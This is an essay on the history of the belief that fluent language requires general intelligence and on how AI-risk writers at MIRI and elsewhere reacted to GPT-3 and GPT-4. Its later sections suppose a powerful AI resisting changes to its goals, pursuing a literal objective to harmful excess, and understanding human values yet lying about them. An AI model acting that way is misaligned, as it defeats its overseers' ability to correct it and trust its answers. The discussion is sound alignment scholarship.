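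The second premise is Bar-Hillel's point about the pen. The conclusion needs something more, because knowing a great deal is different from being able to do most intellectual tasks. A person with an excellent general education can still be hopeless at planning a project, and a program might have the same knowledge without being able to learn anything new. Shapiro lists learning as a separate AI-complete area, which suggests that knowledge is not enough, and asks why anyone should build an intelligent system when they could build a learning system "and send it to school". If a system that is complete in language is also complete in intelligence, it must be able to learn anything that people can learn. Perhaps a truly complete one would be, but then the conclusion is part of the definition of "complete".

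Shapiro makes the same argument about vision more explicitly. He writes that if we take "interpreting" an image broadly enough, then correct interpretation implies general intelligence. That is true, but it would also be true of weather forecasting if we defined forecasting broadly enough.

His list also includes problem solving, reasoning and robotics. If all of them are equivalent to general intelligence, none should be achieved much before the others. A believer in the ordering claim could have tested this on vision, which the Jargon File listed alongside language. If programs without general intelligence had matched people at labelling photographs, that would have suggested that language might not need general intelligence either, though a defender could reply that labelling is not the same as seeing.

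In 2012 Yampolskiy listed a wide range of problems that someone had conjectured to be AI-complete, including dreaming, foreign policy, machine translation, managing changes to biomedical vocabularies, and word-sense disambiguation, such as deciding which meaning of "pen" a sentence uses. When the term is applied this broadly, it mostly means that the person using it found the problem hard.

### Attempts to make the term exact

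Several researchers tried to do better. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who were developing the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, needed a definition of a hard AI problem. They defined a problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the right answers. A program solves the problem if it answers a large enough fraction of randomly drawn instances correctly within a time limit. The problem is hard if no current program can solve it and AI researchers agree that it is hard to write one that does. As Yampolskiy observes, this makes hardness a matter of consensus. The definition suits website security, where only attackers' current abilities matter, but a problem can suddenly stop being hard, and this implies nothing about other problems.

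In 2007, Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir proposed a more ambitious theory, which classifies a problem by how much work a computer and a person each have to do to solve it. According to the University of Illinois's description of Amir's project, he wanted to relate the fundamental problems of AI to each other because researchers had been solving pieces of them in isolation. Shahaf and Amir started from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and let it consult a person. The machine does part of the work and passes the rest to the person, who in the simplest version answers certain kinds of question in a single step. Other versions give the person a realistic speed, a probability of being right, or better performance for better pay.

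If a program that sorts ten thousand photographs by whether they show a cat can only pass them on to a human, the human has to answer ten thousand questions. If it can group near-identical pictures first, the human might answer two thousand. The number of questions left for the human is a useful measure, and it supports some reductions. For example, a machine that understands speech can be used to understand text by running the text through speech-synthesis software first. But both of these are language problems. The model does not establish the reduction claim, which is that a machine that can replace the human on language questions can replace the human on all the others too. Someone would have to show this to get from language to planning or bookkeeping.

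Yampolskiy tried to prove something of this kind. He defines a "human oracle", an imaginary function that takes in and returns strings of text. One version, HumanBest, can do anything that at least one human mind can do. Another, HumanAverage, gives the average decision of all human minds. AI problems are those the oracle can solve, and all of them must be convertible into any AI-complete problem. A problem is AI-hard if it is at least as hard as an AI-complete one, whether or not people can solve it.

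His proof that the Turing test is AI-complete takes one paragraph. Any problem that people can solve has an input and an output, both of which can be written as text. The interrogator can type the input as a question and expect the output as the answer, so every such problem can become a question in a Turing test. The conversion takes almost no time. Yampolskiy (2013) claims the same proof in a later chapter.

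The trouble is in the words "expected answer". An interrogator can ask for a proof of a hard theorem, but a player can decline, as Turing's imaginary respondent did when asked for a sonnet, and still pass. The conversion therefore works only for a special test in which the machine must answer every question that any human could answer. A machine that passed such a test would have general intelligence, but only because the test is defined to include all the problems that general intelligence covers.

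The paper's other reductions depend on the first proof, so they inherit this problem. Yampolskiy reduces the Turing test to question answering by passing each of the interrogator's remarks to a question-answering machine. He adds that the questions must be able to refer back to earlier ones, because otherwise machines like IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at Jeopardy, could already handle them. He classes programming as AI-hard because one could ask for a program that replies to a given remark as an average person would. He says chess is not AI-complete, since a chessboard can hold only a little information.

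This line of work has produced no accepted proof. John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence", wrote on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics that the notion of AI-completeness was worthwhile even though nobody had proved any problem to be AI-complete (McCarthy 2007, *AI-completeness*). His candidate was deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. Mathematicians can express most of their problems in this logic, so a machine that could always do this would be very powerful. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied the next day that the candidate looked AI-hard rather than AI-complete. No program can decide validity in every case. If people cannot compute anything that programs cannot, then people cannot decide it either, so human-level intelligence would not solve it.

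In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every NP problem can be reduced to SAT. He showed how to write out the run of any program that checks solutions to an NP problem as a set of logical conditions that can all hold together exactly when a solution exists, so one construction covers the whole class. "Things that people can do" have no common form that would allow a similar proof. A person can often tell a good translation from a bad one, but nobody has a program that defines the difference, and Shapiro remarks that nobody even has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language.

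A more technical difficulty comes from the definition of a "quick" procedure, which in this branch of mathematics is one whose running time grows slowly enough as the inputs get longer. A person can read only so much in a lifetime, so there is a limit to the length of input people can handle, and how running time grows beyond that limit is not evidence about human abilities.

Without a proof, the ordering claim does not support the reduction claim. A forum commenter objected in 2014 that the ordering claim could be true even if the reduction claim were false.

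### The argument from predicting text

In his 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel complained that researchers were overestimating what word counts could do for translation. He blamed a fashion from seven or eight years earlier, when many people thought that the statistical theory of communication, founded by Claude Shannon, would solve most problems of communication. Some of the people who took Shannon's theory furthest agreed with Bar-Hillel about how much knowledge language requires, but drew almost the opposite practical lesson.

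In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured how predictable English is by having people guess unfamiliar passages one character at a time, using only the 26 letters and the space. When a subject guessed wrong, the experimenter told her the right character and she moved on to the next. In one passage of 129 characters, the subject guessed 89 correctly, or 69%. Mistakes were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In a second version, the subject kept guessing each character until she was right, and the experimenter recorded the number of guesses. When she could see the previous 100 characters, her first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

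The numbers of guesses give limits on how much information each character carries. If all 27 characters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for a reader who knows the previous 100 characters. He attributed the difference to the enormous unconscious knowledge that speakers have of their language's statistics.

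Prediction and compression are closely connected. If a program gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, a suitable code can store that word in about

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}\ \text{bits}$$

so a program that predicts better produces smaller files. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who wrote compression programs, combined this fact with Turing's game. Suppose a program knew exactly how probable every possible human conversation is. Given the conversation so far, *Q*, it could work out the probability of any reply *A*:

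$$P(A\mid Q)=\frac{P(QA)}{P(Q)}$$

A program that knew how likely a person was to give each possible reply could choose its replies at random with those probabilities. Its replies would have the same distribution as a person's, so an interrogator could not tell the two apart. The same probabilities would also let the program compress text as well as possible. Mahoney concluded that ideal text compression is at least as hard as artificial intelligence in Turing's sense.

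Predicting text can take more than a feel for style. To predict the digits printed after "34957 + 70764 =", a program has to add. To predict the word that follows a description of Little John climbing in after his box, it helps to know what kind of pen he is climbing into. But the conclusion is about ideal prediction of what people write, including their mistakes. A perfect predictor that continued a weak student's exam paper would produce weak answers. To get good work from it, a user would have to give it the kind of text that usually comes before a competent person's work. That may be easy, but the reduction claim depends on this further step.

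Mahoney thus accepted Bar-Hillel and Shapiro's premise that handling language as people do takes human knowledge and reasoning. He inferred that researchers should work on predicting text. He proposed testing progress in AI by how well programs compress a standard text, because this gives an exact number and needs no judges. In 2006 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter put up a prize fund of 50,000 euros for compressing a 100-megabyte sample of Wikipedia. The size of an entry includes the program that unpacks it, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside the program.

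The premise that language needs general intelligence cannot by itself explain why writers on AI risk overlooked text predictors, since Mahoney held it and it led him straight to text prediction. Those who held it and ignored text predictors must have had some other reason. They might have thought that other methods would reach general intelligence sooner. Or they might have thought of language as a problem that a machine either solves or does not, as the word "complete" suggests, and so expected nothing of interest from a partial solution. Compression, however, can improve gradually, with the number of bits falling a little every year.

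### Why average prediction can improve first

Developers train a language model to reduce its average error over a huge amount of text. The illustration below uses invented numbers to show how little of that average may depend on the kind of inference that worried Bar-Hillel.

Imagine two programs that predict text equally well except at words that depend on the sense of an earlier word, like the sense of "pen". The story about Little John might continue with "He reached in between the", and the next word is "bars". The stronger program has worked out that the pen is a playpen, and gives "bars" a probability of 0.9. The weaker program has not, and divides its probability equally between "bars" and some word that would suit a writing pen. The word costs the weaker program log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, and the stronger one log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. The inference has saved

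$$\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}\approx 0.85\ \text{bits}$$

Now suppose that one word in a thousand is like this, and that words cost about 5 bits each on average. (Shannon's limits imply between 3.3 and 7.2 bits a word, if a word and the space after it take up about 5.5 characters.) A thousand words then cost 5,000 bits, and the saving is

$$\frac{0.85}{5000}\approx 0.017\%$$

of the total. If the weaker program instead learned enough about spelling, grammar and common phrases to make every word 1% cheaper, it would save 50 bits, which is about sixty times as much. Training rewards both improvements, but it rewards the second far more.

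Readers would not notice much either. In 500-word articles, the length that GPT-3's judges read, one of these words would appear in about every second article. The weaker program would choose the wrong sense about half the time, so it would make about one such mistake in every four articles, which a reader might blame on careless editing. Bar-Hillel admitted that a whole page, or even a whole article, might contain no sentence like the one about the pen. Occasional ones were enough for his argument, because he was comparing machines with professional translators, whose clients expect them to get even the rare hard sentence right. Someone judging whether a person wrote an article has a much lower standard.

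Bar-Hillel described how this kind of average misleads people. A program might be able to translate a twenty-word Russian sentence into English in a few tens of thousands of ways. If it settles sixteen words and leaves three possibilities for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 versions remain. It has eliminated more than 99% of them, and its builders feel almost finished. He called this a case of the "80% fallacy". The last 20% of the work takes many times as much effort as the first 80%, and he thought that a few percent would always stay out of reach.

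The numbers in the illustration could be quite different, but even if one word in fifty depended on a hard inference, the saving would be only about 0.34%. More seriously, a program that learns roughly how big things are can use that knowledge in many other sentences, so learning it saves more than one word would suggest. Once a model has learned the common patterns, more of the remaining improvement has to come from words like "bars", so training a larger model for longer favors learning the harder inferences as well. This fits the order of events, since GPT-3 wrote convincing news articles while it still had trouble with questions about cheese in the fridge, and GPT-4 could do a good deal more.

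## What writers on AI risk said about language before 2018

Writers on the dangers of advanced AI took the idea that language is AI-complete from computer scientists and added little to the argument for it. They cared about it because it implied that people would get very little warning between a machine that understands English and one that can do everything. Most of what they wrote on the subject is brief, often a sentence in a book or a comment on a forum, so the exact wording matters.

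### Bostrom's short step

The best-known statement is on page 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom writes that common sense and natural language understanding had proved difficult for machines, and that many people at the time regarded fully human-level performance at them as AI-complete, meaning about as difficult as building a machine with general human-level intelligence. He says that anyone who made an AI that understood language as well as an adult would, in all likelihood, have made one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or would be a very short step from it.

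Bostrom allowed that a machine might understand language while general intelligence was still a very short step away. Such a machine would refute the claim that general intelligence must come first, but Bostrom's claim would fail only if the remaining step turned out not to be very short. He did not say how long such a step might take.

Bostrom also did not say how anyone would take the step from language to general intelligence. The builders might adapt the language machine to other work, which is the reduction claim. Or they might be skilled enough by then to build a general machine soon after, perhaps by another method. His definition compares how difficult the two problems are, which fits the second possibility better.

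Bostrom was writing about understanding, which is more than fluency, so GPT-3's news articles would not have met his condition. He also did not make the agency claim, since he did not think that a machine able to hold a conversation must also pursue projects in the world. A later chapter discusses "oracles", systems that only answer questions, perhaps typed in ordinary language, though he thought that even an oracle could be dangerous.

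The same chapter describes how a surprisingly simple method turned out to be enough for chess, which might have made Bostrom doubt the belief. He found it tempting to speculate that general reasoning, or some key part of programming, might also be achievable with a simple method, but he did not extend the speculation to language.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also discusses machine translation. The notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which the researcher Katja Grace ran online in 2014, summarise the book's list of ordinary uses of AI, which includes translation, hearing aids and route-finders. Bostrom knew that newer translation programs learned from large collections of translated text, and that their programmers did not need to speak the languages. But he treated rough translation as a useful product and full understanding as an AI-complete problem, and did not discuss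 programs that fell between the two.

### Yudkowsky and the English sentence

Four years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had endorsed a much bolder claim. Yudkowsky co-founded an AI risk research group later named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a 2010 LessWrong discussion, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a sceptical commenter said she could imagine a machine that might someday understand a sentence in English, but not a superintelligence that controlled Earth's destiny. She thought the two were on completely different scales.

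Another user replied that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and compared the difference to the gap between George W. Bush and Einstein, which they also considered modest. The user added that sixty years earlier, the sceptic might have accepted that a computer would one day play a legal game of chess but not that it would beat several grandmasters at once, which took only a few decades. Yudkowsky answered "Well said" and said he would have to try to remember the tagline.

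This is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, because he was complimenting someone else's phrase in passing. The phrase means that the gap between understanding English and dominating the world is small, which is close to the second half of Bostrom's sentence. It leaves open whether general intelligence or language will come first. The only hint of timing is that the commenter doubted the step would take as long as the few decades that chess took.

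Confidence in this belief came from placing every mind on a single scale of intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates the idea with made-up scores, giving rats 30, chimpanzees 60, a village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100. If computers gain two points a year and reach the village idiot in 2050, they reach the average person in 2054 and Einstein in 2055. People are so close together on this scale that a machine which does anything in a fully human way has already covered most of the distance to Einstein.

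This works only if each machine has one score. A program that gets 100 for prose and 40 for planning a trip has no single place on the scale, and how well it writes doesn't show how soon its planning will improve. Alexander warned that his scale was just an example, and risk writers knew that machines would be uneven. Grace made this point in the *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, she wrote, the first human-level machine will be much better than people at many of them. It follows that earlier machines will be superb at some things and poor at others. Her reasoning allows language to be one of the things machines do well early, while the belief that language is AI-complete would put it near the end.

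One participant in the 2010 discussion objected that someone who agreed with the claim would have agreed just as eagerly, a few decades earlier, that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than playing a good game of chess, and that by 2010 the chess claim was almost certainly false. Others answered that "understanding" implies a much deeper model than "playing" does. One of them said the fair comparison would be with a program that could learn chess, or any other board game, without having the rules built in, and then play it at an expert level.

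In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero came close to the system described in that comparison. It learned to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any person, without a built-in model of the rules. It could do little else, so the reply to the chess objection fails even for chess, although its author could still argue that language is different.

Another comment in the discussion was that the word "understanding" tacitly presumes general intelligence or consciousness. If Yudkowsky read it that way, the tagline is much less surprising. It then means that a generally intelligent machine would be fairly close to controlling the world, and is not a prediction about programs that are merely fluent. The commenter did not know whether chess would have seemed the same when people thought it required intelligence.

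### Tests and scenarios

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, included conversation among several tests for artificial general intelligence in a post for the institute called *What is AGI?*. One was a Turing test on the terms of the Loebner Prize, in which a program would have to fool half the judges in a free conversation of about thirty minutes that also involved sound and pictures. The others were to walk into an ordinary house and make coffee, to take a university degree alongside human students, and to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

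Using a Turing test in this way commits a writer to a version of the ordering claim, because any machine that passes will count as generally intelligent. A machine that passed the conversation test but could not earn the degree or do the jobs on the list could undermine that claim, because it would show that the tests do not all measure the same thing. Muehlhauser was offering rough working definitions, not a theory of language.

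One passage of Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* leans the other way. He imagines that AI in 2020 is good at a few simple games but lacks common sense. Between 2020 and 2050 it improves at specific problems such as machine translation and self-driving cars, and by 2047 some programs seem to have vaguely human abilities at the level of a young child. In late 2065 machines are still less intelligent than a smart adult, and in 2066 they are far smarter than Einstein.

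Alexander wanted to show how suddenly a field can move from slow progress to superhuman performance, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. He got the dates by adding fifty years to the history of computer Go. In 1997 the best Go program beat an eleven-year-old who had given it an enormous head start. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

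The scenario does show that a risk writer in 2016 could imagine translation improving for decades while general intelligence remained far away. He grouped translation with driving as a specific problem. Elsewhere in the FAQ, however, he wrote that no AI in the world could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test, and he took this as a sign that machines had nothing like people's flexible intelligence. Someone who uses reading to gauge general intelligence will be impressed when a program learns to read, and may then conclude either that general intelligence has arrived or that reading was a bad gauge.

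### Armstrong's super-chatterbots

Stuart Armstrong, a risk writer at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed in Oxford, predicted something much closer to what happened. He was willing to bet that the first entity to pass the Turing test would not be conscious or intelligent. *The flawed Turing test*, which he had published by May 2013, discusses what a pass would prove by comparing overprepared pupils with a rat-tracking machine that turns out to converse.

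His reason was Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a measure, the more others will find ways to score well on it without having the quality it is supposed to measure. Nearly everyone in AI had heard of the Turing test, so the first machines to pass it would be ones designed to pass. He pointed to Watson, IBM's quiz-show winner, which could answer Jeopardy questions but had no other skills of an intelligent being.

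Armstrong thought that large amounts of data and statistical methods might produce "super-chatterbots" that were good at nothing except conversation, but whose text would be almost impossible to tell from a person's without long and tedious effort. If asked to plan something, they would produce designs that sounded good but failed, because they would be repeating other people's plans with small changes.

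He therefore rejected both the ordering claim and the reduction claim, a year before *Superintelligence* came out of the same institute. His prediction about the ordering held up well, and his description of plausible plans that fail matches what people saw when they used early chatbots. He was wrong to think that fluent machines would have no other abilities, since GPT-4 could write working programs and answer exam questions in dozens of subjects. His reason was also slightly off, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, not to pass Turing tests, and the ability to sound like a person came with that training.

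In a reply to Armstrong's post, one reader described an experiment that bears on why people overlooked text predictors. He had tried to write stories using Google. He searched for "Fred was bored and", picked the next word from the results, and searched again with that word added. When the phrase grew so long that only about ten pages contained it, he took a word from a page that wasn't just repeating the same text, then deleted words from the front of the phrase until more results appeared.

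He was predicting text by hand, and the results discouraged him because the sentences rarely stayed on topic for longer than the phrase he was searching with. On reflection he thought "unpromising" might be too harsh, and said he would happily mine the web for grammar and idioms if he were entering a Turing test seriously. But he felt he needed "a new and different idea for putting some meaning and intelligence behind the words." Another reader told him he had reinvented the Markov chain, a text generator that chooses each word based only on the last few.

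The method fails because it needs exact matches. Almost every ten-word phrase on the web is new or nearly new, so the more of the story the method takes into account, the less evidence it has about what comes next. A language model uses the same internal numbers for all text, so what it learns from one sentence affects its predictions about others that share few of the same words. It can therefore continue a page that nobody has written before, without looking for earlier copies of its phrases.

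People could dismiss the Google method without believing that language was AI-complete. The text it produced was bad, and more web pages would have fixed it only slowly. Anyone who remembered such attempts in 2013 had good reason to expect little from text prediction, whatever they thought about general intelligence.

Other readers defended the Turing test. One argued that the test is strong because the judge may ask anything and the machine only has to do as well as the human beside it. He suggested asking which is heavier, a big toe or a jumbo jet, then which is heavier, a symphony or a sonnet, and finally which of those two questions was more metaphorical. A machine with prepared answers would need an answer to the third question for every possible pair of questions before it. The argument works against Block's kind of machine, but not against a language model, which does not store its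 replies.

Another reader complained that Armstrong would keep changing the test, asking for music once machines could chat and for calculus once they could compose. Armstrong replied that he would ask the chatbot to do calculus, the calculus program to do music and the music program to chat. This is a sensible way to test the reduction claim, because a machine's success at the task its builders trained it for shows very little about whether it can do anything else.

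### Nobody had described a reduction

The reading group reached Bostrom's passage in its first week, in September 2014. Grace asked the participants whether they thought common sense and natural language understanding were AI-complete, and why.

One participant called AI-completeness a seductive notion. He wrote that it sounded technical because it borrowed the idea of a reduction from mathematics, but that he had not seen anyone describe how to use an AI with perfect language understanding to make another that proved theorems or did philosophy. The arguments he had seen amounted to this: language and general AI are both very hard, nobody knows how to do either, and so they must be the same problem. He accepted this as a reasonable rule of thumb, as long as people remembered that they could be badly wrong about what is hard.

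He also suggested a possible reduction, in which people would teach the AI in ordinary language, as they teach a child. He thought the details were worth writing out, especially the parts that did not quite work.

A pupil has to remember a lesson after it ends, which a machine that starts every conversation afresh does not do. A pupil also has to practise, because someone can understand every sentence in a book about chess openings and still lose to a stronger player. Teaching a machine by conversation gives it skills only if it can already learn as children do, and that ability is a large part of general intelligence. The proposal to reach general intelligence by teaching a fluent machine through conversation therefore assumes much of what the teaching is supposed to produce.

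The participant then distinguished two groups of problems that people call AI-complete. Some are problems that programmers will probably not solve before they create superintelligence. Others are problems whose solutions people could easily adapt to make human-level AI. Although he thought the mathematical analogy was empty, he still expected that perfect machine translation would not arrive before AGI (the ordering claim). He was much less convinced that a perfect translator could be turned into an AGI (the reduction claim).

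In reply, one person argued that language involves nearly all human thought, so a machine could not have either without the other. Another said that "true" language understanding was trivially AI-complete, because matching a competent speaker requires most of a competent person's other abilities. The same reasoning makes Shapiro's "complete" natural language system intelligent by definition.

The most accurate prediction in the exchange came from a participant who did not equate translation with understanding. This person wrote that translation programs were getting very good and might in time become impossible to tell from competent native speakers, but that they worked by recognising patterns in a massive body of translated text. Elsewhere in the same week's discussion, someone wondered whether Google might use its growing store of human knowledge as a data set for building AGI. The reply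 was that Google was still quite a way from AGI, and the conversation moved on to government regulation.

Ideas close to the ones that produced GPT-3 appeared on the forum where many risk writers talked to each other, but only as asides, and nobody in the discussion followed up on them.

### What the belief implied about an AI's goals

The belief would matter to AI safety even if it had no effect on which programs people paid attention to, because it bears on how anyone could tell a powerful AI what to do. The reasoning goes like this:

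1. A powerful AI will pursue the goals that its builders gave it and may resist attempts to change them, so the builders must get the goals right before it becomes powerful.
2. The builders can state the goals in English only if the AI already grasps what English speakers mean.
3. No AI will grasp this until about the time that AI becomes generally intelligent.
4. A generally intelligent AI will soon be too powerful to correct.
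5. Therefore the builders must specify the goals in some way that does not depend on the AI understanding English.

The third step is the ordering claim, applied to understanding instead of fluency. The fourth depends on AI progressing quickly after it reaches human level, which Alexander argues for in the FAQ. He points out that the fastest supercomputer of 2016 was about two hundred times as powerful as the hardware that the Go program AlphaGo used in its championship match. If someone moved a human-level program from that hardware to the supercomputer, it would think the same thoughts two hundred times as fast.

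Specifying goals without English is very difficult. Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated this in a 2017 talk with the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Written as a function for the broom to maximise, the order might be

$$U=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the cauldron is full}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The function gives no weight to the state of the floor. The broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, and one more bucket makes a full cauldron very slightly more likely, so the broom keeps pouring and floods the room.

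Mickey could add a term for the floor, but he would then need others. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building. The wish is granted when she is thrown out of it. If he adds that she must live, she may survive with terrible burns. A human rescuer would not need to be told any of this, just as Bar-Hillel's readers did not need to be told the size of a playpen. Both difficulties arise because people leave out whatever any adult would know.

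An AI that understood language early could supply the missing parts. Mickey could describe a flooded room with a full cauldron to the machine and ask whether this is what he wanted. Nobody would have to write a function that covers floods, because the machine would have learned about them from what people write. In the 2017 version of its technical agenda, MIRI also called it implausible that anyone could put an operator's full intentions into machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. It recommended that AI systems learn people's preferences from data, much as a program can learn to recognise cats although nobody can write down a rule for what a cat looks like.

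It is less clear whether AI risk writers thought goals were hard to specify because they expected language to come late. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post that began a long dispute over what GPT-4 implied for MIRI's views, gives this explanation only as a guess, in a footnote. Texts from before 2018 mostly give other reasons why goals are hard to specify.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI came closest to this belief in a 2013 essay. He considered the shortcut of telling a young AI to adopt friendly values once it was clever enough to understand them. He objected that someone would have to code this instruction into the AI before the program understood what "friendliness" means. He also doubted that getting an AI to understand "Be friendly!" would be any easier than programming friendliness directly. He thought that making a machine grasp human concepts in general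 might first require a detailed account of how people's beliefs and values work.

His main argument, though, would hold even if machines learned English early. An AI acts on the goals it has, and understanding what its makers intended does not give it a reason to adopt their intentions. MIRI's technical agenda makes the same point with contraception. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to lead to reproduction do not give up contraceptives as a result. On this view, an AI could correctly explain what Mickey meant and still keep pouring water.

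In the same 2017 talk, Soares discussed simply telling an AI to follow some moral precept. He objected that such instructions have to be vague to cover so much of human ethics, while engineers who build safety-critical software want precision and begin with goals of limited scope. He did not object that the AI would fail to understand the words, and his objection would still apply to a machine with a perfect command of English.

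## How risk writers explained the surprise after GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and people wanted to know whether writers on AI risk had expected anything like them. Several of those writers answered. In hindsight, people tend to remember being less wrong than they were. Risk writers' reputations also depend on judging AI well, so they have a reason to describe a mistake as small, and their critics have a reason to describe it as large. An answer is more credible if it was given before GPT-4 came out, if it is unflattering to the speaker, or if older writing supports it.

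### Yudkowsky and Bensinger on what they had expected

The earliest useful answer comes from a typed conversation in late 2021 (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked how far GPT-3 counted as evidence against Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky conceded that it was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky himself had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, which abilities machines would have before AGI. "Not especially that come to mind," Yudkowsky replied. He said that, on his model of the future, he wasn't supposed to know such things except in rare cases.

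He gave this answer early and it doesn't particularly flatter him, so it is probably sincere. But it doesn't quite settle what he believed, because a person can assume something for years without counting it as a prediction. His approving reply in 2010 to the remark about understanding an English sentence could easily have expressed such an assumption.

By 2021 Yudkowsky accepted that a machine could talk well without being close to general intelligence. He described GPT-3 as having a "subhumanly shallow kind of thinking", with far more breadth than any person but less depth than someone at the 10th percentile of human intelligence. Ngo asked him to imagine a later model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said a program could do this without being able to do any science, if it was repeating points it had read. He thought this skill was even less relevant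 to scientific talent than a calculator's arithmetic.

He still expected some abilities to arrive together. He thought it would be quite weird if, for a long time, machines could converse like people and were ambitious enough to run their own corporations but were not much good at science. He had also become less sure that people sit close together on the scale of intelligence. DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best, longer than he would once have expected.

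In 2023, the day after *Time* published his call for a moratorium on training larger AI systems, Eliezer Yudkowsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not believed AGI would come from "stack more layers", which means making the same kind of neural network bigger. GPT-4 had got further than he expected that method to go, although he noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how it built GPT-4. He said he no longer knew whether language models could reach AGI.

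Yudkowsky also said he had thought too little about the period in which machines would have some abilities but not others, because he had found it much easier to picture the endpoint, where they have them all. He said that in 2012 he would not have named language models as the way forward, and that they had turned out more "uncannily semi-human" than he could reasonably have predicted at the time.

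This explanation attributes the mistake to what he pictured rather than to a theory about language. Someone who pictures only the endpoint will overlook machines that talk well and reason badly, but also machines that prove theorems and can't hold a conversation. Believing that fluent language requires general intelligence would have led him to overlook only the first kind. When Patel asked how his model of intelligence had changed, he said "Very little." A sceptic could say that he confessed to a failure of imagination because doing so left his theory intact. But the explanation fits what he had told Ngo before GPT-4 existed, when he had less to explain away.

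He also told Patel that a system that could accurately predict what Eliezer Yudkowsky writes would have to do the kind of thinking Yudkowsky does, including reflecting on his own thoughts and asking how to change the world. He suspected that at some point a "new coherence" would appear inside such a system and something strange would start to happen. He called this "not airtight logic" and didn't think the systems of 2023 were smart enough for it to apply.

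His argument resembles Mahoney's reasoning about ideal text compression, but adds the claim about agency. Both arguments concern a near-perfect predictor, so they imply very little about what a mediocre one can do. Someone could have fully accepted his argument in 2012 and still had no idea whether a program like GPT-3 would write good news articles, because GPT-3 was nowhere near perfect prediction.

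Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, said that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach GPT-3 or GPT-4 levels of language ability "so early (e.g., before it can match humans in general science ability)". He called this an update to some of their models of AI. Matthew Barnett quotes the statement in a footnote to his 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*.

His example is nearly the ordering claim, with general science ability in place of general intelligence. It is a little weaker, because someone with no opinion about the order would also have failed to predict that language would come first. But a person with no opinion would have had nothing to update, so Bensinger and Yudkowsky probably did lean towards thinking that language would come late.

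### The dispute over GPT-4 and human values

Barnett was more interested in what the surprise implied for AI safety. People who had read Yudkowsky's story about the burning building had been arguing that GPT-4 refuted it, since GPT-4 understands perfectly well that nobody wants their mother thrown out of a window. MIRI's staff had been replying that they always expected AI to understand this, and that the hard part was getting it to care. Barnett thought both sides were skipping a step. He argued as follows:

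1. People at MIRI said it would be hard to obtain a function that reports how good or bad an outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would.
2. Anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good, and its answers are about as sensible as an average person's.
3. So this part of the problem is easier than MIRI had portrayed it.

Such a function requires more than an AI that understands human values, because one that only understands them might lie or stay silent. Barnett thought having the function would still leave the problem of making an AI pursue what the function recommends. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about people, or that MIRI had ever expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

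For the first step he cited, among other things, a paper on value learning in which Nate Soares warned that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". He guessed that MIRI had thought the step was hard partly because its staff expected machines to understand language only just before AGI, too late to make use of the ability. His evidence was Bensinger's admission and Yudkowsky's 2010 compliment, which are weak support because neither mentions goals or values.

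Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard to get superintelligences to predict something as simple as which outcomes a person would approve of. He considered it theoretically straightforward to give a machine accurate beliefs but theoretically hard to shape its preferences. He said he had brought up the complexity of human wishes because it makes the second problem worse. Putting anything into an AI's preferences is already shaky, he argued, and it is more dangerous if the thing is long and complicated than if it is a single bit of information.

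One commenter suggested measuring the complexity of values relative to what the machine already knows. Let $K(V)$ be the length of the shortest full description of human values, and $K(V\mid M)$ the length of the shortest description for a machine that already has a good model $M$ of the world, including people. Then it may well be that

$$K(V\mid M)\ll K(V)$$

To use invented numbers, the full description might take a million bits, while a machine that had read the web might need only a few hundred to point to the right part of what it knows. Another reader took Barnett's position to be that a programmer could now write a very short program that calls GPT and asks what is good. The reply was that a very short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and that nobody thinks this solves any part of the problem.

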